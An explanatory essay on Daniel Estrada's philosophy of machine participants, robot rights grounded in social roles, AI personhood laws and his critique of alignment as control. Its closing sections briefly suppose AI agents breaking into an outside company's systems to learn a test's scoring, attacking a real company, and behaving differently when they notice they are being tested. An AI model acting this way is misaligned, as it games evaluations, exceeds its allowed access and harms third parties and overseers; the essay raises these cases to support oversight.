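# Daniel Estrada on machines as members of the moral community and alignment as human control

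## Who is Daniel Estrada, and how did his view of machines develop?

Daniel Estrada is a philosopher at the New Jersey Institute of Technology who writes about the social standing of robots and other artificial agents. He holds that some machines already take part in human social life, and that they can deserve protection for that reason, whether or not they are conscious. He has argued this in a doctoral dissertation, conference papers and journal articles, and has also written online as @eripsa. In a footnote to his journal article *Human supremacy as posthuman risk* (2020), Estrada called his work on the social status of artificial agents a "philosophical and scholar-activist project". The syllabus for his spring course *STS 351 Minds and Machines* (2025) has one lesson on robot rights and another on the ethical treatment of robots.

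Estrada's argument involves ideas that are easy to confuse. The *moral community* consists of those whose treatment is governed by shared moral norms. Members may have duties, be objects of other people's concern, or both. Most adults are both, while a newborn has a claim to care but no duties. A being has *moral status* when it matters morally for its own sake, and not only because others care about it or own it. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, whereas slashing a painting wrongs the people who own or love it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, discussing Estrada in the blog post *the social role defense of robot rights* (2017), compared present-day robots to flags and historic buildings. He accepted that people ought to respect such things, but said that their claim to respect derives from human beings.

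*Alignment* means making an AI system's behaviour conform to human values or intentions. In *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*, Estrada (2018) contrasted this aim with deriving right action from first principles, and pointed out that a well-aligned machine need not be a moral agent. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), on robots capable of open-ended learning, argues that full alignment is impossible in theory and in practice, and examines when society could accept the remaining failures. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) consider both the danger that unaligned systems pose to humanity and the danger that people will mistreat systems that merit moral consideration.

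### The work from 2007 to 2023

Estrada began his project in 2007 under the working title *Rethinking machines: artificial intelligence beyond the philosophy of mind*, which he kept for the dissertation he completed at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in 2014. In January of that year, with a first draft done, he started to present the thesis on his blog. The opening post, *Rethinking Machines part 1* (2014), contains the definitions that the argument needs. In the dissertation, Estrada (2014) claimed that some machines are "independent participants in their own right" in social practices. This claim was about what machines are and left open what anyone owes them.

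Others were moving in a similar direction. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) traces the robot-rights work of David Gunkel, a communications scholar, back to the last chapter of a book he published in 2007. It also credits the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh with the first explicit use of the term "social-relational", in 2010, for an approach to a robot's moral standing that considers its relations with people. Estrada came to similar views through the philosophy of technology and through reading Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science. In the 2014 post, he called his position "hardly unique".

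Estrada first made the moral claim in 2017, arguing that some robots that already existed deserved rights because of their social roles. He did so in "Made of Robots", a video talk that opened an online series on the philosophy of technology. In February 2018, he brought the argument into the alignment literature at a conference on AI, ethics and society in New Orleans. He drew on Turing's demand for "fair play" toward machines and concluded that people may have to change their own behaviour if they want machines to align with them.

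His 2020 article, which grew out of conference talks the year before, instead criticises "human supremacy", the view that policy should systematically privilege human interests. It also warns against deciding the standing of agents by sorting them into types. Later that year, in *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, written for a workshop on the broader impacts of AI research, Estrada (2020) extended the criticism to the method of AI ethics. Drawing on the political philosopher Charles Mills, he argued that AI ethicists reason from idealised pictures and give too little attention to actual conditions, including domination and exploitation.

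Three years later, he returned to the vocabulary of his dissertation. In *AIdeal*, an article on the history of ideas about sentience, Estrada (2023) proposed a notion of participation that "deflates" the debate over whether AI systems can be sentient. In 2014 he had wanted to reduce the influence of the philosophy of mind on the study of technology. He now described the sentience debate as a crisis of ideology, in which competing ideals make artificial sentience look both necessary and impossible, and he recommended turning to the material conditions in which people and machines interact.

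### The argument of the dissertation

About half of the dissertation concerns Turing's fair play, and the other half argues against the "dual natures" theory of artifacts, the ordinary things people make. A physical description of a hammer gives its mass, its shape and the hardness of its head, and can account for everything the hammer does as a physical object without mentioning carpentry. A functional description adds that the hammer is for driving nails. The philosophers Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers, whose 2006 statement of the theory Estrada quotes, hold that technical artifacts have two natures, as physical structures and as things with functions that refer to human intentions. On this view, a hammer has a purpose "only in relation to human intentionality". Kroes and Meijers exempt living things from this rule. Estrada also quotes several other writers who share the general view,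 of whom Peter McLaughlin is the bluntest: "No agent, no purpose, no function."

To state his disagreement, Estrada gives three ordinary words a technical sense in *Rethinking Machines part 1*:

- An *artifact* is any product of human construction, including things without a function, such as art, waste or carbon in the atmosphere.
- A *machine* is any functional artifact. Cars, hammers and bridges all qualify.
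- A *tool* is any functional artifact whose functional character depends on human mental activity.

Every tool is therefore a machine, and every machine is an artifact. The dual natures theory also implies that every machine is a tool, which Estrada denies. His counterexample is what he calls *machine participants*, functional artifacts whose function cannot be fully explained by any person's design or use of them. If they exist, he concludes, the dual natures theory is at least incomplete, if not false.

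Estrada holds that a function can depend on a mind in two main ways, through design and through use. In design, makers produce a thing with an explicit function in mind. In use, someone puts a thing to a purpose its maker may never have considered, as when a person props a door open with a brick. Either relation is enough to make a machine a tool. A machine participant must stand in neither relation, which makes Estrada's task harder than it first looks, because an opponent who loses the argument about design can still argue from use.

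Estrada discusses design through a dispute between Turing and Ada Lovelace. Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage had planned, could originate nothing and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. This is a strong claim that machines depend on design, since it traces whatever the machine achieves to the person who instructed it. In 1950 Turing proposed building a machine with a mind like a child's and then having it learn, which Estrada reads as a response to Lovelace. Turing had already described a learning machine in a 1947 lecture that Estrada quotes at length. Turing said that the machine must have contact with human beings so that it can adapt to their standards, and that chess suits this purpose because the opponent's moves provide the contact.

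Applying the two tests to this chess machine goes a step beyond Estrada's own wording, but it shows where his case is strong and where it is weak. The engineers write the rules of the game and a procedure for learning. The machine develops its preferred openings and its way of defending a bad position by playing people, so an account of the engineers' intentions leaves out much of how it plays. A defender of dual natures can reply that the machine still does what its makers built it to do, which is play chess, and that a thing's function is what it is for, not the details of how it performs. This reply seems right, so learning alone does not get a machine past the design test. A slot machine also produces results that nobody foresees, yet its function is still wholly the work of its designers.

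Estrada's argument is stronger on use. A person may well be using the chess machine to practice or pass an evening, but people use human opponents for the same purposes, and nobody infers that a human opponent's part in the game is just to be useful. An opponent makes threats, answers them, and wins or loses. The machine does these things too, and a proper description of the game has to include them. In his abstract, Estrada rejects the idea that design and use "exhaustively" describe what artifacts do. He can accept that people built the machine and use it, as long as those facts don't fully explain its role.

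It is less clear whether that remainder is independent of human minds. Chess exists because people keep up a practice with rules, and "opponent" is a role within that practice. A defender of dual natures could trace the machine's function to the shared intentions of a community rather than to individual designers and users, much as one explains the value of a banknote. Estrada instead proposes studying large systems of people and machines with network theory, which represents both as nodes and their interactions as links. He expects this approach, which describes people and machines on the same terms, to yield new ways of designing and managing such systems. It avoids starting from the mind, but it does not by itself show that a node's position in a network is a *function*, and a follower of Kroes and Meijers has no reason to concede that it is.

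However, dual natures theorists exempt living things from the claim that functions depend on human intentions, which gives Estrada room to object. A heart's function is to pump blood, although no person intended it to. These theorists therefore need to explain why nothing that people build could ever acquire a function in a comparable way.

### Tool or mind

Estrada thinks philosophers overlooked machine participants because of how they had framed the debate about artificial intelligence. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle distinguished "weak" AI, the claim that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, from "strong" AI, the claim that a computer with the right program *is* a mind and literally understands things. Searle accepted the weak claim and rejected the strong one. Estrada objects that this leaves only two options for a machine. It is a tool if it has no mind, and if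 it does have one, the fact that it was built presumably stops mattering.

Estrada finds that another philosopher, John Haugeland, states the second half of this outright. Haugeland holds that a mind is a certain computational structure, and that electronics would matter only because they make a working model easier to manufacture. Estrada calls this the *technological irrelevancy thesis*. On this view, a thinking computer would be an artifact only incidentally, just as a person is only incidentally made of meat. Surgeons can replace a heart or a liver with an artificial one without changing what the patient essentially is.

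Estrada argues that the irrelevancy thesis is hard to reconcile with the dual natures theory. If an artifact's nature depends essentially on human purposes, then a machine that became a mind would have to stop being essentially an artifact and become essentially something else, and the theory does not explain how that could happen. This is a real difficulty for anyone who fully holds both views, but less of one for Searle, since Estrada only infers that Searle accepts the thesis (he writes "presumably"). One could also hold that a thinking machine would be both an artifact and a mind, just as a sheepdog has a mind of its own and was also bred for a job.

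This objection does not refute Estrada's historical complaint. He wrote that philosophers in the classic debates asked only whether computers could be minds, and so concentrated on the small subset of machine participants that reproduce some important feature of the human mind. They largely ignored the effect that "semi-autonomous, socially embedded machine agents" might have on people, which left them badly prepared for unthinking machines that do a great deal alongside people.

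None of this shows that a machine participant matters morally. If a machine's function is independent of its maker's intentions, that affects how we explain the machine, but many things have functions that no human mind gave them, and we owe them nothing. A weed's roots are for drawing up water, and a gardener who pulls the weed out does it no obvious wrong. The dissertation abstract describes some machines as "active, though often unrecognized, community members", but it ties that membership to contributing to social practices, which is a weaker claim than saying they belong to the moral community.

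Estrada himself later distinguished taking part in social life from warranting protection. Replying to readers under Schwitzgebel's post in 2017, he said he would call a thermostat in a social setting a social agent, but he was not sure that it did anything for which rights would be a reasonable protection. On his view, then, participation alone does not justify protection, and he needed a further premise. The social-role argument of "Made of Robots" was meant to supply the premise that some machines play a part in social life that itself gives people reason to protect them, whatever their inner states.

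## Why does he think machines without feelings can deserve rights?

Estrada's case for robot rights rests on what a machine does among people. Eric Schwitzgebel, writing about "Made of Robots" in 2017, reconstructed the core of it as two premises, from which the conclusion follows:

1. Some robots are already "social participants", deeply incorporated into the social order.
2. Social participants of this kind deserve respect and substantial protections, or "rights", whether or not they can feel joy or suffer.
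3. Therefore some robots that exist now deserve rights.

Schwitzgebel called these rights "cheap" because a robot needs no consciousness or feelings, and perhaps no cognition, to have them. Most other defenders of robot rights expect robots to deserve rights later, once they have minds somewhat like those of people or other vertebrates.

The first premise is easy to accept. Estrada had been describing machines as participants since his dissertation, and a robot that carries lunches along a busy street plainly has some part in social life. The second premise is the contentious one.

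### Corpses, teddy bears and hitchBOT

Estrada compares these machines to corpses and teddy bears. People treat a corpse with respect although it feels nothing, and many find it creepy when someone abuses a teddy bear. Schwitzgebel pointed out that neither reaction requires the object to have rights. The right to decent treatment of a corpse may belong to the person who died or to the relatives. Abusing the bear may reveal something unpleasant about the abuser, or hurt the child who owns it.

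Schwitzgebel nonetheless thought that social roles might explain these reactions too, and added the examples of flags, classrooms, websites, parks and historic buildings. Someone who wrecks a historic building arguably harms a whole society and not just the owner. He put hitchBOT, a robot that hitchhiked across Canada, in the same group. Its creators then sent it to hitchhike in the United States, where pranksters in Philadelphia destroyed it. This was a loss for the enthusiasts who had been cheering it on as well as for its creators.

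One reader replied that property rights already protected hitchBOT, just as they protect a car parked outside overnight. That seems right about the law, but it leaves out the enthusiasts, who didn't own the robot. Still, everyone Schwitzgebel lists as having lost something is a person. If a stranger in an empty lot smashed a second hitchBOT that nobody followed and its makers had abandoned, it would be hard to say who had lost anything. But if the robot had a claim of its own, the stranger would still have wronged it.

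Schwitzgebel saw one relevant difference between robots and flags. Robots can act, though he meant only that it is reasonable to treat them as though they had beliefs, desires and goals. This gives robots a richer role in social life than flags have, and he allowed that it might be enough to justify the word "rights". But he still thought robots' claim was derivative, and that Estrada would need another argument to show otherwise.

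### Does Estrada's reply meet the objection?

Estrada answered in the comments, mainly addressing an anonymous reader who had said that a light timer can "act" too, and that if robots have rights then so does a microcontroller. He said he was claiming only that some machines deserve consideration for rights because of their social role. Roles are extrinsic properties, meaning that a thing has them through its relations to other things, as a person is a landlord only in relation to tenants. Machines play different roles, so giving one a right doesn't require giving it to every circuit. He could therefore exclude thermostats, while delivery robots work in public and might need protection there.

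This deals with the microcontroller but leaves open which roles call for protection. The thermostat remark suggests that a role calls for rights when its occupant needs protection to perform it. An ambulance passes that test because it has to get through traffic, and the law makes other drivers give way. But it has priority for the patient's sake, so nobody concludes that the ambulance matters for its own sake.

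So the reply does not answer Schwitzgebel's objection. If anything, an extrinsic basis for rights makes it easier to say that the claim comes from the people around the machine. Estrada may not mind, since in the same comment he called the standing of robots in public spaces a live question "independent" of their intrinsic moral value as persons. On that reading, he and Schwitzgebel differ mostly over whether to use the word "rights", and the social-role argument gives people reasons to protect some robots without giving those robots moral status.

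### Delivery robots in San Francisco

Estrada's main example was a few days old. He wrote that the day after he published the video, the mayor of San Francisco threatened to ban delivery robots, which he considered "an issue of robot rights". The legislation's sponsor was in fact Norman Yee, a member of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. *High-Tech Haven San Francisco May Kick Delivery Robots to the Curb* (Darrow, 2017) covered the proposal that May. The original text, still legible as deleted passages in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 244-17* (2017), would have made operating a delivery robot on any public sidewalk a misdemeanour, with each trip punishable by a fine of up to $1,000 or up to six months in jail.

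According to KTVU's *SF's Proposed ban on delivery robots dropped in favor of permit program*, pedestrian groups strongly supported the ban and business groups, including the Chamber of Commerce, opposed it. By the end of the hearings, Yee had rewritten it as a permit scheme, while insisting that "our sidewalks should be prioritized for humans". The version that passed in December allows companies to use robots only for research and development testing. No more than nine robots may have permits at once across the city. A human operator must stay within 30 feet, and the robot must make a warning noise and yield to pedestrians and cyclists. According to San Francisco Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Devices*, the city's guide to the scheme, each company may have up to three robots, and each permit is limited to 180 days, with up to two 90-day extensions.

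In his 2018 paper, Estrada asked whether such robots have a right to use public space, and how far a ban would infringe that right. But the ordinance makes sense even if the robots have no interests of their own. Companies hold the permits, carry the insurance and pay the penalties. With a ban, they would have lost business and their customers would have been deprived of a service, while pedestrians would have kept more of the sidewalk. Yee also pointed out that the city keeps bicycles and Segways off sidewalks, and nobody thinks this is unjust to the vehicles themselves.

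Estrada could answer that a human courier doing the same job needs no permit, and that fair play means holding people and machines to consistent standards when they do the same task. It would be reasonable to ask a city council why only the robot needs a permit. However, the courier may walk on the sidewalk because any member of the public may, with or without a parcel, so a robot can't inherit that freedom by taking on the role of courier.

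Estrada's second reason for protecting service robots is that crowds often bully and abuse them. He thought that protecting them "seems necessary" whether or not they qualify as persons. The San Francisco scheme offers a little protection by requiring companies to report public tampering with their robots to the city. Pennsylvania has been more permissive. It legalised delivery robots and classified them as pedestrians, according to coverage linked in a 2020 news report, *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as pedestrians*. A legislature can evidently give robots the legal status of pedestrians without deciding whether they matter morally.

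### From legal agent to principal

In the 2018 paper, Estrada also looked for a legal model that would suit service robots. He considered service animals but rejected the comparison, because animals feel pain and service animals help people with disabilities use places that would otherwise be closed to them. But service robots work for technology companies, and he found it "implausible that they can 'suffer' in a morally salient way". His defense of their rights therefore didn't depend on their having a hidden inner life.

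He turned instead to *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, a 2011 book by Samir Chopra and Laurence White. A *legal agent* acts on behalf of another party, the *principal*, and owes that party loyalty, as a lawyer does to a client. The agent's right to operate depends on how faithfully it can represent the principal and on the nature and scope of its role. Estrada applied this idea to delivery robots, self-driving cars, and social media bots that campaign in elections. We would decide what a campaign bot may say by looking at the standards for anyone who speaks for a campaign. He considered this a question of social policy rather than engineering.

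Estrada himself worried that tying rights to roles might amount to a "3/5th compromise for robots". Under the compromise of 1787, the US Constitution counted three fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats in Congress, which gave the slaveholding states more power without benefiting enslaved people. Tying rights to roles could similarly create new social divisions and weaken the idea that human rights are universal and inalienable. He also noted that agency law developed out of slavery and indentured servitude.

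He answered that a robot need not remain a servant. Lawyers and accountants act for clients and are still full legal agents. Being a principal is another role, with standards that the law could define. A robot could begin by acting for a human principal, then serve as a principal for other robots, perhaps as their manager, and eventually become its own principal, at which point it would have full legal agency.

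Lawyers remain persons while acting as agents, but they were persons before they took on any clients, so acting as an agent isn't what makes them persons. The middle step doesn't help much, because a robot that manages a delivery fleet is still carrying out the company's wishes, like a foreman. To be a principal for itself, the robot would need interests of its own to serve, and the social-role argument was supposed to avoid the question of whether a machine without feelings has any.

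Corporations are a counterexample, since they feel nothing and the law still lets them hire agents, own property and sue, so a legislature could create the last step by statute. But we normally explain a corporation's legal powers by what they do for people. In *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, Sætra (2021) accepts that robots could be treated somewhat like limited liability companies if that served a social need, but warns against concluding that legal status brings moral status. Estrada wrote that his scheme deserved elaboration elsewhere, and his bibliography lists a paper in progress with Chopra on whether a robot ban violates robot rights.

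Basing rights on roles, as Estrada does, has the advantage that nobody has to rank people and machines by their capacities. Fasel argues in *Robot Rights without Human Frights* that the main threat to human rights and status comes from scholars who ground AI's entitlements in its individual characteristics. A weakness of Estrada's approach is that roles end, and a delivery robot taken out of service loses whatever protection its job gave it. A retired courier keeps every basic right, so roles cannot be the whole basis of rights for people.

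### "Robots cannot suffer"

By 2020 the most common objection was that AI is neither biological nor alive, so it cannot suffer like an animal and cannot belong to the moral community in a way that earns it consideration. Estrada tried to show that suffering is not the only thing that counts, rather than argue that robots suffer.

Estrada's first example was the conservationist Aldo Leopold, whose 1949 "land ethic" gave weight to soil, water and air. These feel nothing, but ecological communities depend on them, and Estrada concluded that they warrant a central place in our norms. This shows that we can have strong reasons to protect something that cannot suffer. But Estrada would protect soil for what it does for a larger community. By analogy, a robot would deserve protection for what it does for society, and Schwitzgebel already accepts this reason for protecting historic buildings.

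Estrada also cited Kate Darling, a researcher on robots and law, who observed that legal protection for animals tends to follow public attitudes more than biology. United States law protects horses but not cows from slaughter for food, though the two animals differ little in any way that could justify this. Darling's IEET essay *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* similarly suggests that our moral consideration of robots may depend more on our own feelings than on qualities built into them. This is plausible as a prediction about law but weak as an argument about what robots deserve, because the natural response to the horse and cow example is that the law treats cows unfairly.

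Estrada also argued that the emphasis on conscious experience reflects a Western European and mostly Christian outlook. He mentioned Shinto, African and African diasporic thought, and First Nations philosophy as alternatives that do not put humans at the top of a hierarchy of value. He is right that critics shouldn't assume everyone shares their starting point. But some of these traditions may value a river or a stone because they find spirit or life in it. Someone who thinks about robots that way believes robots have an inner life, which doesn't support the view that inner life is irrelevant.

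Lastly, Estrada recalled that people have long used biological differences to justify oppression by race, gender and disability. From all this he concluded only that biological factors *alone* should not count as prima facie justification for excluding artificial agents from the moral community. Most people who care about suffering could agree, because their criterion is the capacity to suffer. They would admit a silicon machine that could suffer and exclude a living plant that could not. Estrada's conclusion defeats an objection based on biology but does little to answer the one based on suffering.

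### Criticism of the wider relational approach

The views closest to Estrada's face similar problems. *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, 2025) criticises traditional theories for relying on properties such as rationality, sentience and species membership. Coeckelbergh's earlier *Towards a social-relational approach* based moral standing on how an entity appears to us within a particular relationship and its social setting, rather than on certain knowledge of what the entity really is. Estrada emphasises public roles more than personal experience, which affects how well the standard criticisms apply to him.

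Sætra criticizes the tradition of Coeckelbergh, Gunkel and others, and doesn't discuss Estrada by name. He makes three objections. First, if a robot's standing depends on how people perceive and treat it, then people are still the source of all value. Second, relational views still rely implicitly on properties, because how we relate to a robot depends on what it is like. Third, people form attachments to almost anything, so relational views might have to give standing to a child's security blanket or the volleyball in the film *Cast Away*.

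Estrada can fairly answer the volleyball example, since a castaway's private affection does not give the ball a role in public life. He can also admit that a robot needs certain abilities to fill its role, because he claimed only that inner states are irrelevant, not that all properties are. The charge of human-centredness is harder for him to answer, because people set up the roles and decide which of them deserve protection, and he later criticised AI ethics for putting humans first. Sætra himself does not think human-centredness is necessarily bad, and he credits relational views with getting past the chauvinism that counts only humans.

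Barrow (2022), in *Thinking unwise*, draws on the philosophers Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum to make a different point. If something has moral status, every moral agent has a reason to protect it, whereas a relationship gives reasons only to those who are in it. Barrow's example is Boomer, a military robot whose soldiers gave it a funeral and two medals. A stranger who had never heard of Boomer would not share the soldiers' reason to honour it. Public roles give reasons to more people than personal bonds do, since a stranger also has reason not to kick over a working delivery robot. But strangers have the same sort of reason not to break a traffic light, so a reason that applies to everyone is not enough to establish moral status.

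### The law on AI personhood in 2026

American legislators have been moving quickly in the opposite direction. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states with bills since 2022 that declare AI non-conscious, bar it from legal personhood or contain related provisions, and lists four where they have passed: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported in April that Tennessee's bill, SB 837, had passed the legislature, although The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still described it as pending in June. Oklahoma's House approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March. In September, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported that Representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill under which AI could not be considered a person or used to avoid criminal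 liability.

The sponsors' reasons vary. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* lists religious belief, child safety and the wish to keep humans accountable for harm. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*, the Oklahoma sponsor, Cody Maynard, calls AI "a man-made tool" that should have no more rights than a hammer. His view resembles the theory of artifacts that Estrada attacked in 2014. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, finds an inconsistency in Idaho and Utah, which deny personhood to AI but have also passed laws declaring that embryos are people. Some defenders of embryo personhood appeal to what an embryo could become, and the essay notes that one could make the same argument for AI.

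The Regulatory Review objects that these laws are premature and close the question permanently. The second objection is overstated, because a later legislature can repeal a statute, but there is a better case against declaring facts about consciousness by vote. Ohio's bill does this most openly. According to Pluribus News' *States want to clarify*, it would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from legal personhood.

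The declaration about sentience may not undermine Estrada's argument, because he never claimed that the robots were sentient. A ban on personhood would not obviously prevent a city from licensing delivery robots or punishing people who vandalise them, but it would block the final stage he outlined in 2018. SAN reports that the Idaho and Utah laws stop any government body from recognising AI as a legal person, and a robot could hardly act as its own principal in a state where no court may treat it as a legal person.

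## What does he think is wrong with treating alignment as control?

The 2018 paper in which Estrada defended delivery robots was mainly about alignment. Many alignment researchers want a guarantee that AI will conform to human values, arguing that a small, harmless-looking error could quickly become a serious threat to human safety. Estrada observed that they focus overwhelmingly on keeping the machine within the bounds of acceptable human behaviour. The view that alignment consists only of constraints people place on machines can be called *alignment as control*, though Estrada did not use the phrase. He said he was not criticising the alignment literature directly, but he argued that alignment also requires constraints on how people judge and interact with machines. He found this idea in a 1947 lecture by Alan Turing.

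### Turing's 1947 lecture

In a talk to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, an early computer design, Turing considered an argument that no machine could be intelligent. Logicians had proved that, for certain formal systems, any machine built to sort the provable formulas from the unprovable ones must sometimes fail to answer. According to the argument, a human mathematician who got stuck would look for new methods of proof, and so ought eventually to reach a decision about any formula.

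Turing replied that "fair play must be given to the machine". Its builders could let it sometimes give a wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and we readily give them another chance, but the machine "would probably be allowed no mercy". He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". The theorems leave open how intelligent a machine could be if it sometimes makes mistakes.

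Turing also asked for fairness about training. A mathematician is taught for years, which he compared to putting instruction tables into a machine, and even then adds little to human knowledge. Turing argued that it would be unreasonable to expect a machine to work out a great deal alone. It needs contact with people to adapt to their standards, and he made this point with the chess games that Estrada had discussed in his dissertation.

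Estrada took from this passage the demands that people judge a machine by the standards they apply to a person doing the same task, and that they let it learn from their behaviour if they expect it to meet those standards. Neither demand implies that the machine can think. Estrada believed Turing argued for that separately: a universal computer can do the work of any other machine, so if the brain is a machine that thinks, a computer can think too. Someone who doubts the premise about the brain can still object to judging machines by a double standard.

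The demand for contact is less radical than it sounds. Anyone who wants a dog to come when called has to spend time with it, and we wouldn't normally call this a concession to the dog. Likewise, people have to let a machine observe them because *they* want it to behave well. Alignment researchers have already accepted that a machine has to observe people. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer mentions approaches in which an AI starts out uncertain about human preferences and learns about them from human behaviour.

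Estrada's demand on evaluators is more distinctive, and he extended it in 2020. He quoted the philosopher Peter Asaro's suggestion that robots might one day simply demand their rights, and added that society would also have to become capable of treating such a demand as a potentially legitimate political act. He thought people could begin this change without waiting for more impressive machines, as Turing had begun it while the first general-purpose computers were still being built.

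### The Fair Play Turing Test

In 1950 Turing proposed his imitation game, in which an interrogator holds a conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a machine. Most commentators treat the game as a benchmark for intelligence, which a machine meets if the interrogator can't identify it after a few minutes. Critics usually object that imitating a person is not enough for intelligence.

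In 2000, the philosopher Colin Allen and two colleagues proposed a similar benchmark for moral agency, the Moral Turing Test. A machine passes if nobody can tell it apart from a human in a conversation about moral actions. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz objected in 2016 that the test's reliance on imitation creates "an unbridgeable gulf between its method and its goal". Estrada answered that this problem matters less for alignment, because a machine with no moral agency can still be dangerous if its goals are bad.

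His own proposal is the *Fair Play Turing Test*, which a machine passes when it meets the standards people already use to judge human performance at the same task. Suppose a pharmacy uses a machine to answer its telephone. On the benchmark reading, the machine passes if callers can't tell that it is a machine. The Moral Turing Test would apply the same standard to conversations about right and wrong. Under Estrada's test, the manager would review the machine's calls with the checklist used for the staff, and it could pass even if every caller knew it was a machine.

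On this reading, Turing chose conversation because people routinely judge one another's intelligence by it, not because it has special status as a sign of intelligence. Estrada also thought that asking whether a machine is "merely imitating" may introduce a new standard, since we rarely ask this about people. He took a similar position on language models in a post of May 9, 2023, written as eripsa, where he said that nobody can consistently hold that these models are capable and impressive but "still aren't actually intelligent". The post was about intelligence and did not mention control, but it fits his test, under which anyone who accepts fluent conversation as evidence of intelligence in a person should give a reason for discounting it in a machine.

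However, there may be a good reason to ask how a machine came to give its answers, because the same answer can be evidence of different things depending on who gives it. A student who solves an unfamiliar problem has probably understood it, but one who saw the answer the night before may not have. So the question is not always prejudice, and an examiner would ask it about a student suspected of cheating.

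### Hostile questions, driverless cars and campaign bots

Estrada considered the hostile questioning common in demonstrations of Turing's test "straightforwardly unfair", because an intelligent human wouldn't hold up well under it either. He cited the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2014 conversation with Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that had made the news for allegedly passing the test. His point is reasonable for small talk, but in some jobs people have to withstand hostile questions. A bank clerk must not give out account details to a caller who lies, flatters and threatens. If a machine takes over the clerk's job, fair play requires holding it to the same standard, which means having testers lie to it as well.

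Many people would defend the unequal standard for driverless cars. Estrada accepted that we might expect a driverless car to be safer than a human driver. He called this a failure of fair play but said that it need not be unethical or require correction. It shows that we have more than one standard for driving and no consistent way of assessing all drivers. A city that demands fewer crashes from software than from people may have good reasons, such as the ease of improving software, or it may be tolerating dangerous human driving out of habit. Estrada's test would lead the city to ask which explanation is right but would not settle the question.

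For campaign bots, he would begin with the rules for human campaigners. If a volunteer may not lie about the date of an election, neither may a bot. Bots differ from volunteers in that one operator can run thousands of accounts. The same rules can cover this, since a person who invented a thousand supporters would also be deceiving voters. But a rule that works when faking a crowd takes months may be very hard to enforce when it takes minutes.

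In his 2020 article, Estrada also asks whose standards a bot should meet. Human rights activists in Mexico had used Twitter bots to evade state censorship, organising around the hashtag #Tanhuato. The armed forces saw the bots as attacking their honour, while the human rights commission saw them as promoting access to a report of abuse. Estrada concluded that the "classification and alignment of bots is already a political issue". He also mentioned a civil liberties group's objection that a law requiring every bot to carry a label would also apply to bots used for protected speech. Although he did not present the Mexican case as an argument against control, it may be his best one. The activists already controlled those bots, and the army would have preferred to control them itself, so saying that people should constrain machines leaves open which people should do it.

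Estrada does not oppose all constraints on machines. In the same article he wrote approvingly of Darius Kazemi, whose bot swapped the subjects of news headlines. The bot sometimes produced what looked like insults to transgender people, so Kazemi added a filter to catch them. Estrada also praised guidelines for bot makers that include the principle "A bot is an extension of its creator's will". In 2018 he wrote that "we don't want every machine to align to our standards", without specifying the exceptions.

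### Would fair treatment make a powerful machine safe?

Even a perfectly fair evaluation shows only that the machine did as well as a qualified person on the test, not how it will behave elsewhere. With people, we can assume much of that without testing. Half an hour can be enough for a driving examiner to judge a learner, because the examiner can assume that the learner will recognise a child in a dinosaur costume as a child, is afraid of crashing and does not want to go to prison. Software that drove just as well for half an hour might share none of this, and any fault in it would be in every car that ran it. The same test therefore gives less assurance about the machine, so anyone who wants equal assurance has to test the machine harder.

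Turing's leniency about mistakes also suits mathematics better than some other work, because a colleague can correct a bad proof. If a very capable system made a mistake that put it beyond human control, there might be nobody able to give it another chance. Demanding near-infallibility in that case need not reflect prejudice against machines, because it would be just as sensible to demand it of a person with the same power.

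Fair play also requires a human standard for the task, and there might be none for a superintelligent system that does things no person has imagined. Conitzer imagines humans who serve the interests of ants. In one of his stories, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them to kill them. The ants cannot object because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is. In another story, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. Conitzer assumes in each case that the alignment method is technically feasible, so the difficulty comes from the limits of the ants' concepts. But control has the same problem, since people also have to write constraints using human concepts.

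Software is also easy to copy. Suppose hundreds of copies of an AI agent, all taking the same cybersecurity test, broke into an outside company's systems to learn how the test was scored. Human security testers also have to stay within the systems they have agreed to test, so the agents would have violated the ordinary standard. But a company that hires a human tester does not have to plan for hundreds of copies of that tester doing the same thing.

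Human error could also lead to a break-in. If testers told an AI that it was in a simulation but had mistakenly connected it to the internet, the AI might attack a real company. Such a case would partly support Estrada, since part of the remedy would be to change how people run tests. But those changes would include sealing the network properly, which is a form of control.

The AI company Anthropic gave a further reason for caution in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), the document it uses to train its general-access models. Current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, so Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. A model with flawed values could still pass a fair test if the test missed the flaw or if the model behaved differently when it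 noticed it was being tested.

### What could a defender of fair play answer?

Estrada's 2018 paper does not address this objection, so the replies here are inferred from his position. The most natural reply is that people in dangerous jobs already face strict standards. Airline pilots return to the simulator throughout their careers, and new surgeons operate under supervision. A defender of fair play could accept very demanding tests for powerful AI if the reason is the system's power and the lack of evidence about it, and not simply that it is a machine. Anthropic's reason for oversight meets this condition, because mistaken beliefs and flawed values are good grounds for supervising a person too. But a surgeon can expect supervision to end after a good record, and the defender would want to know what record would be enough for an AI.

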